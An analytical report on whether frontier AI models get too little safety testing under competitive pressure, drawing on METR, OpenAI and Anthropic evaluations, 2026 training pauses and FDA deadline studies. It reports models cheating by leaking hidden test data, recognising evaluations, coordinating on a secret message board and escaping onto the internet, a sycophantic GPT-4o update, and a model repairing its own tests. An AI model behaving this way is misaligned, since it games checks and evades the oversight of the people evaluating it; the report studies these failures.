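An evaluator with four days could finish the work on the familiar model, but would have to leave out more than half of the work on the new kind of model.

AI systems might eventually take over the design of tests as well, but they have done it badly so far. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article. That is one organisation's judgement, and writing variations on an old test is easier than inventing a new one. But OpenAI's figures also suggest that AI is weak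 at this kind of work. Its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and evaluating models. The lower figure comes from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

A useful new test may start with one person's unusual idea. Andrew White's discovery about GPT-4 and chemical weapons, for example, depended on his idea of connecting the model to outside sources. A program can then repeat the test on every later model, perhaps within hours. The GPT-4 tester who told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months may have been describing discoveries like White's. If so, this suggests that people need time to think when a model can do things nobody has a test for.

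Even with unlimited computers, a set of tests takes at least as long as its longest attempt. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set. If one attempt at a long task takes a model two days, and the evaluator needs three rounds to repair faults in the test software, the work takes six days however many attempts run in parallel.

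Shortening a long task may change the test's result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's finding that agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets grow and the tasks get harder. A comparison that stops early would therefore overstate the model's ability relative to people's.

The same article explains why METR had to check its results. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress in the first scores, but METR verified their gains carefully and found that they were random noise.

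Cheating makes checking even harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to score its work. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon was 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours, because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks. METR believes the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator may have to rewrite tasks and start again.

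METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it may behave just as well in 600 automated conversations as in 20 manual ones, and the larger sample would only make testers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

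Automated scoring is also biased, because it only works on tasks with answers that a program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and so exaggerates what models can do on the job. A hurried evaluator could therefore underestimate a model by failing to elicit its full abilities, or overestimate it by testing only clear-cut tasks.

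Better tools help least with *uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people by comparing their work with and without it. A developer can recruit participants in advance and analyse the results faster, but participants still need time to do the work, and laboratory cells still need time to grow. Automated tests aren't a reliable substitute. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on Anthropic's set of biology tasks, but experts in an uplift trial found it slightly less helpful and made slightly more critical errors with it. AI has also made some uplift studies harder to run. METR noted in its February report that many software developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how long each task takes.

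### When a model outgrows its tests

Automated tests are most informative while a model still fails some of them. In late 2024, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench hacking challenges within ten attempts. Fourteen months later, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them within 30 attempts, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing hacking benchmarks to track progress. The tests were still fast, but with scores this close to perfect, evaluators could no longer use them to tell a capable model from a much more capable one.

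Anthropic had the same difficulty with a more serious question, whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its automated tests could rule this out only if the model scored below a certain level, and the model roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model on long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the job with current or near-future scaffolds, though some thought it could with a sufficiently powerful scaffold.

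Their doubt had some support, since an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's score on one automated test. Suppose a developer investigates further only if a model scores above 60, and the model scores 35 with the standard scaffold. A tester who used only that scaffold would clear the model, while one who had time to build the better scaffold would record a score above 70. OpenAI acknowledges this general problem in its framework by treating any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

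OpenAI's two-stage system therefore saves the most time on models that are clearly below the thresholds. As models approach the thresholds, more cases need deep dives, unless someone has built harder automated tests. Evaluators can build some of these tests between launches, but they are struggling to keep up. In April 2026, Lee warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). In November, METR's own staff reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

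METR has used two very different schedules to study whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model over an internet connection. It used five tasks and called the evaluation preliminary. Its 11-week assessment inside the company gave it deeper access as well as more time, so comparing the two can't show how much the extra time alone helped. Even after the longer assessment, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted from its report had several plausible interpretations. Faster tests would not have settled which interpretation was right.

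### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, nine days after publishing its new safety rules, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

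According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and so had a trial of the update with a small number of users. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch to catch what the measurements miss. Some said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no pre-launch test. The company weighed their impressions against the good results and launched the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

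Another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same good results. OpenAI said that its automated tests were not broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour, and that its user trial lacked the right signals. The testers did not need more time to notice that something had changed. The main failures were that OpenAI had no test for the behaviour and that managers gave little weight to a warning they already had. At that time, OpenAI mostly used tests for problems such as deception to track progress, and did not let them block a launch directly.

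With a few more days, testers might still have turned a vague impression into a specific question, written some prompts and compared the update with the old model. But managers would first have had to treat the impression as a reason to wait. OpenAI did not say how long the testers had or blame a shortage of time, though a company has little reason to volunteer that explanation. The fault became obvious in two days, but that is a poor guide to how long an internal test would have needed, because by then ChatGPT's users at large were talking to the model.

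The episode also weakens the case for testing minor updates lightly. OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination, partly because a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Because an update can change how a model treats people while barely changing its dangerous capabilities, old test results may be a reasonable guide to an updated model's capabilities but a worse guide to its behaviour.

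OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. Automated tests will make sycophancy quick to find in later models. Letting testers' impressions block a launch may matter more for faults that nobody has thought to measure.

### A model that repaired its own tests

The system card for Opus 4.6 includes a short section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Anthropic disclosed there that it had used the model extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested the model, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this work to influence measurements of its own abilities.

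The model probably did save time, since a good programming model can speed up finding and fixing faults in test software. But testers lose some independence when they ask the model under test to do this work. It could make a mistake in the scoring code that a hurried engineer would miss. If it had harmful aims, it could also lower its score on a dangerous task or make a failed safety test look like a software fault.

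Anthropic didn't think that Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk. It considered dangerous, coherent aims unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and it had found no evidence of them in this one. The first reason doesn't depend on the tests that the model helped to repair, but the second may be partly circular, since some of the evidence could have come from those tests. An older model that testers already understood would be a safer assistant, although it might be a worse programmer. Anthropic said it was developing mitigations, and warned that under compressed timelines, teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

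Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies would not. But he argued that transparency was no substitute for oversight, and called for independent evaluators with real authority. His point applies to automation generally, because outsiders who see only the final scores can't tell which model wrote the scoring code or whether a person checked it.

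The section is also unusual evidence about testing time because a developer admitted to time pressure under its own name. Anthropic did not say where the pressure came from, but the shortage of time was a reason for the automation, as frequent releases were at OpenAI. A company in that position can truthfully say that AI made its testing faster even if its testers wanted more time.

### Which tests can tools shorten?

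The table gives a judgement for each kind of test, based on the tools that developers and evaluators had in late 2026.

| Kind of test | How far tools can shorten it | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Known capability tests on a model like the last one | From weeks to days or hours | The longest single attempt |
| Known attacks on new safeguards | A great deal | Testers can't start until the safeguards are ready |
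| Long, open-ended tasks | Somewhat, if attempts run side by side | The length of each attempt, repairs and checks for cheating |
| The search for new dangers or new attacks | Little so far | People's expertise and ideas |
| Uplift studies | Little | The pace of the participants and of laboratory work |
| Checks on whether good behaviour is genuine | Perhaps not at all | Models recognise tests, and evaluators lack access to internal systems |

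Most of the savings are in the top rows, where a developer has an advantage over an outside evaluator. The developer owns the automated tests, can run them on every checkpoint, and knows which parts of a model have changed. Its team might therefore need only a few days with a final version, while an outsider starting from nothing needs weeks.

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra in 2026 fits this pattern. NPR reported that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four. A voluntary standard that SecureBio and several other evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, but SecureBio is a specialist in the field and still could not fit its full assessment into a week. OpenAI's own teams may have tested what SecureBio left out, but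 nobody outside the company had checked that work.

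## Did testing time move with competition between 2023 and 2026?

The few known testing periods for OpenAI's models up to 2025 fit the idea that companies test less when a rival is close. That pattern did not hold in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back models or training runs even though the leading companies were at least as close as before. They said they used the time mainly to repair their security, and some of the delays interrupted testing instead of extending it.

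### How long did each lead last?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between that day and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

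These figures make the companies look more evenly matched than they were. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that "the lead has changed hands 17 times", but the new leading model often came from the same company as the old one. Of the five longest leads after GPT-4's, three ended when OpenAI surpassed its own model. Epoch's dates and scores imply that OpenAI led from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and again from 16 April to 18 November 2025. The second lead lasted 216 days, more than four times the median lead for a single model. The median would also fall if companies simply released models more often.

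Many leads were too narrow to measure reliably. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. Epoch's uncertainty range for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, spans almost 11 points. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

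A lead is also easier to see afterwards than at the time. OpenAI could not know in March 2023 that GPT-4 would stay ahead for almost a year. Race pressure depends on the launches a developer expects from its rivals, and Epoch can't score a model that nobody outside the rival company has tested.

### Testing time beside the lead

The table compares the state of the lead just before five launches with the testing times reported for them.

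| Model and release date | Lead on Epoch's index just before release | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Unknown, because Epoch does not score earlier models | About seven months from the end of pretraining, four days from the dated test of the launch version |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus had ended GPT-4's lead 74 days earlier | One week for the final catastrophic-risk tests |
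| o3, 16 April 2025 | Google had led for two or three weeks | Less than a week for some testers |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | OpenAI led with o3-pro | 28 days for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | OpenAI led with GPT-5 | Less than a week for Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute |

OpenAI's rows look roughly as we would expect if competition shortened testing. Both reports of hurried testing concern models that OpenAI launched after a rival had overtaken it. When OpenAI was ahead again in the summer of 2025, METR had four weeks to test GPT-5.

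The rows do not measure the same thing. The week for GPT-4o was the last stage of in-house testing, the figure for o3 covers an unknown share of the testers, and the 28 days for GPT-5 are how long a single outside evaluator had. Some of GPT-5's testers may have had only days, and some of o3's may have had a month. The Financial Times had also embarrassed OpenAI over o3 in April, giving it a reason to treat evaluators better by August whatever its rivals were doing. Sonnet 4.5 fits the theory only if Anthropic was trying to take the lead with it. Epoch describes it as a mid-size model and scores it three points below GPT-5, so its testers may have had little time because it was a smaller step.

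If a comfortable lead makes a company test for longer, the effect should be clearest in the year after GPT-4's release, but no testing times are known for the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Epoch gives o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, 117 days before its release. OpenAI therefore had some version of o3 for almost four months before customers got it, yet some testers had less than a week with the model. OpenAI may have changed o3 so much in between that testers would have learned little about the released model from the December version.

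### Launches in the same week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same week as Google's annual developer conference. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Epoch's scores for the two models differ by only 0.3 points.

Timing like this suggests the companies were watching each other, but it doesn't show that either cut its tests to meet the date. OpenAI's leaders fixed GPT-4o's launch date before the final tests, though none of the Washington Post's sources said Google was the reason. In February, neither company could have prepared a launch within hours of learning about the other's. A company with a finished model could have moved its announcement by a few days without losing much testing time.

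The February releases do show how longer testing might have weakened a developer's competitive position. If Anthropic had added the 20 business days that evaluators say an independent evaluation often needs, it would have released Opus 4.6 on 5 March, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Epoch scores GPT-5.4 at 156.2 and Opus 4.6 at 155.6, so Anthropic's new model might have been slightly behind from its first day. The difference is well within the margin of error, and Anthropic presumably didn't know OpenAI's date, but it could expect some rival to launch within a month or so. Anthropic admitted that it had tested Opus 4.6 under time pressure but didn't say where the pressure came from. Competition is a plausible source, given how close together the releases were.

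### What held models back in 2026

Competition did not ease after February. Epoch's scores for the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released by June were again 0.3 points apart. There were at least seven delays in the following months, more than would be expected if close rivalry always led companies to launch as soon as they could.

| What the company delayed or stopped | How long | Trigger | Stated or apparent use of the time |
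|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | About four months, February to June | Cyber capability | Building safeguards |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From late July, end unclear | Incidents during its own tests | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | An incident and a possible capability threshold | Securing research systems, extending monitoring |
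| Release of OpenAI's Astra | Up to 27 days after OpenAI announced the delay | A possible capability threshold | Strengthening security |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, end unclear | A series of security breaches | Safety and security work |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks, November to January | A higher internal standard | Protecting the model's weights, improving alignment |
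| General release of some newer Anthropic models | On hold at the end of November | Safeguards not ready | Improving the programs that detect misuse |

The summer's delays followed a series of accidents during testing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* describes how OpenAI gave a group of models problems to measure their hacking skills. The models set up a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating, used it throughout May and June, and eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the system, but the models escaped again two days later. OpenAI did not realise this until July, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its own models had broken into outside companies in three cases and that it had stopped testing its models on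 cybersecurity problems.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to its conclusion on 7 August, based on early evidence, that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Press accounts such as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) tied the slowdown to the incident, but the finding about Astra is more informative about testing, because OpenAI changed its plans after an early result crossed a threshold it had set in advance. Critics of the GPT-4o launch had doubted that a test result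 could change the company's plans.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying Astra. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* dates the model's launch announcement to 3 September, 27 days later. The delay was probably shorter than that, because the original launch date was presumably still to come when OpenAI postponed it. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, as saying in mid-August, about two weeks before the launch, that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

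Public pressure rose in the same weeks. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. Members of Congress demanded explanations, and activists protested outside one of its offices. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to find a way to slow AI down if progress became too rapid. OpenAI may have paused because it was worried about its models, its regulators or both, and nothing it has published shows which.

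The September pause had a similar background. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says it followed a series of security breaches. In one, an agent in a training task got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November, Webtekno could not establish whether the pause was over.

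OpenAI may also have had a practical reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui also reported that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A company that stops training can use some of the same chips to serve customers, so it gives up less by pausing when computing power is scarce. There is no evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but the shortage makes the sacrifice harder to measure.

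### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's postponement differs from the other cases in the table because the company says no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from a 30 November essay in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

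Global News reported that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei did not say how serious the issues were. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the same post describes the best evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining for "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

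The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example to the industry. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, a business risk that reflects race pressure. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The delay will affect a later generation of models, so any commercial cost will also come later.

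### Testing, repairing and waiting

Most of these delays should not count as testing time. Anthropic's six-week delay comes before the next model exists, so it moves the whole schedule and may leave testers with the same number of days between first access and release. The same is true of OpenAI's two-week pause in training. Only the delays to Mythos, Astra and Anthropic's newer models came after a working model existed and before its general release, when they could have given testers more time.

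Even then, a longer testing window may not mean more testing. Suppose a developer plans three weeks of tests, stops all work for two weeks to secure its systems, and launches two weeks late. The window grows from three weeks to five, but the testers still work for three. They might even work for less. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. In August, OpenAI wrote that some of Astra's training and evaluations met its new security requirements, but that a significant number of tasks remained paused until engineers could move them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. In September, it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models.

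During the August pause, OpenAI had people attack its research environments to look for ways out, and it ran smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour before resuming the largest run. This work was useful, but much of it tested the systems that contain the models rather than the models themselves. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power that monitored work needs, so later tests will cost more to run.

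A company can take longer to train or release its models and still give outside evaluators very little time to test them. SecureBio got only four business days with Astra, although OpenAI had delayed the model for safety reasons. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after Amodei's first essay calling on the industry to slow down.

### Delays under pressure

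These delays could have happened even under strong race pressure, because the best testing time depends on the cost of delay relative to the cost of faults, and both can rise together. For the invented developer whose model has 20 serious faults, a fivefold rise in the cost of delay cut the best testing time from 23 weeks to 6.9.

Now suppose that a rival's model hacks another company, and managers decide that each fault could also cost them five times as much. The best testing time goes back to 23 weeks. Without the extra competition it would be 39 weeks, but anyone who looked only at the length of the tests would think that competition had made no difference.

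Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which slowed down in August while its closest rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI's pause therefore counts against the strong claim that no company will wait unless its rivals do. However, Axios noted that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market. Another escape just before a listing could have harmed OpenAI far more than losing two weeks of training.

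In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and company president Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They said they increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and argued for shared rules so that more cautious companies aren't left at a disadvantage. They had an obvious interest in making the pause look like a sacrifice, and gave no figure for how much it set OpenAI back. Still, if they meant what they wrote, OpenAI was under race pressure when it paused.

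Investors' reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay is even weaker evidence than it first seemed. The company's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

Race pressure may even have caused some of the delays. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the companies were moving so fast that they didn't take the time to do things well, and that this explained the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If she is right, race pressure led to careless tests, which caused accidents that then forced the companies to stop.

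Some of the evidence points to a more ordinary cause, a contractor's mistake. In Anthropic's three cases and a similar one at Meta, the contractor Irregular accidentally gave models access to the internet. Such a mistake can affect careful customers as well as careless ones. But it doesn't explain why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic at first failed to notice what their models were doing, a failure that fits Toner's account better.

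Competition might also lengthen testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that companies also compete to look responsible. When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If testing time works the same way, competition for customers would shorten it and competition for researchers would lengthen it.

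Amodei offers no figures, and he is describing his own company's strategy. In a mostly sympathetic commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI. He adds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes fails to do it, and sometimes has little choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see.

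### Too many changes at once

Short tests and close competition tended to occur together in 2024 and 2025. This is only modest evidence for race pressure, because several things changed at once between launches. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI lost its lead, adopted its first rules for testing catastrophic risks and built a model that added speech but little new ability in text. By the time it tested GPT-5, it had regained the lead, faced public criticism of how it tested o3 and, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering, promised to let behavioural problems block a launch.

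Four possible influences on testing time are a close rival, better testing tools, a large step in capability, and a recent scandal. If each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways. Testing times are known for only about half a dozen frontier launches, so most of these combinations are missing from the data, and the times were measured in different ways. If tests were short whenever a rival was close, but the tools had also improved each time, it would be impossible to tell from the dates which of the two was responsible.

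More launches would help explain changes in testing time only if the possible causes varied separately. In 2026 they mostly did not, because the accidents, the political pressure, the shortage of computing power and the stock market listings arrived within months of one another. The most informative case would be a company with a wide lead and no recent accident testing a major new model for as short a time as before, because it would be hard to attribute the short testing to a close rival.

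## What do other industries show about testing against a deadline?

Half a dozen AI launches are too few to show whether a short test was hurried. Drug regulators have made hundreds of decisions under deadlines, and they keep records of what happens to patients afterwards. In the United States, drugs approved just before a deadline seem to have had more safety problems later, although some of the regulator's staff dispute this. Drugs that simply had quick reviews had fewer. The Covid-19 vaccines are another reason not to judge tests by their length, because companies developed them in under a year but ran much larger trials than usual.

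### The drug-review clock

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Before 1992 it had no time limit. That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviewers. In turn, the agency aims to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The deadline for a standard drug was originally 12 months and fell to 10 months in 1997. The deadline is six months for a "priority" drug, which improves significantly on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative.

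No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing them could have cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. A late review also doesn't count toward the target. Reviewers in the ninth month of a 10-month review have a strong reason to finish within weeks, but once they miss the deadline, another month matters much less. If the deadline governs their decisions, approvals should bunch just before it and thin out afterwards.

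Carpenter and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still under review. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, the rate was lower in month six than in month four or month eight.

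For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress shortened the deadline. The drop after month 10 was not statistically significant, but the fact that the peak moved with the deadline is good evidence that the deadline caused the bunching. It is hard to think of a scientific reason for reviews to start ending in exactly that month.

Average review time also fell, from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures that KFF Health News summarised. But the FDA's drug centre had more than twice as many staff in 2005 as in 1981, so the averages alone don't show whether a typical drug got less work or the same work from more people.

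### Did hurried approvals go wrong more often?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. The 2012 study made a similar comparison over a longer period, between drugs that the FDA approved in the deadline month or the month before and drugs approved at any other time. Its statistical model controlled for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience.

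The table shows the results for 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
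| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 3.27 means that if 5% of other drugs later got a boxed warning, about 15% of drugs approved just before a deadline would too. The estimate for withdrawals is much less certain because withdrawals are rare.

The FDA objected as soon as the 2008 study came out. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at its drug centre, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the comparison group of other drugs was small and possibly unusual. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding factors. After correcting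 the data and including those factors, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also disputed the 2008 study.

FDA staff had their agency's reputation to defend, but they also knew the records well, and misclassifying a few drugs could change the result for an event as rare as a withdrawal. A separate study by Downing and colleagues, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This effect is smaller than in the 2012 study, but the outcomes were not identical. The 2017 study counted warnings, safety communications and withdrawals together, and only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn.

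They also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. The most likely explanation is that the FDA can approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear, so quick reviews include many easy cases. A priority drug approved in its sixth month was approved both quickly and close to its deadline, so they had to separate the two effects statistically. According to the Healio (2017) summary, 23.6% of approvals came near the deadline, far below Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two counts probably used different definitions of "near".

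Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. If this is the mechanism, a deadline can cause harm even when most of the review is thorough, because it leaves less time for the people who decide what to do about the findings. OpenAI's preparedness team warned of the same problem when it told the advisory group that it would have little time to analyse GPT-4o's results.

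### Bunching without a formal deadline

Drug regulators also hurry before dates that are not official deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Almost 19% came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at month-end, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries only.

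None of these regulators is known to face a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending work before a break. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to fall due that month. In the United States, the adverse effects were also more numerous in years when more of the approvals came in December.

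The FDA replied that the pattern was largely historical. According to a spokesperson quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, before the 1992 law almost 40% of approvals came in December, and the FDA has since spread them out more. That may weaken the American result, but it doesn't explain the surge in other countries.

Even if the extra harm is real, slower decisions would not necessarily be better overall. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the December rush leads to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The estimate depends on reports of suspected side effects, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

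### The Covid-19 vaccines

The vaccine programmes of 2020 show that development can take much less time without a matching cut in testing. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, for emergency use on 11 December. Vaccines normally take years, partly because companies finish one trial and study the results before finding money for the next, and invest in large-scale production only when success looks likely.

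In 2020 the companies overlapped these steps. Pfizer and BioNTech ran early and late testing as stages of a single trial, and manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government paid for much of this work at other companies and agreed to buy Pfizer's doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The companies and governments risked money to save months, since the doses of a failed vaccine would have been useless, but they kept the large trials that compared each vaccine with a placebo.

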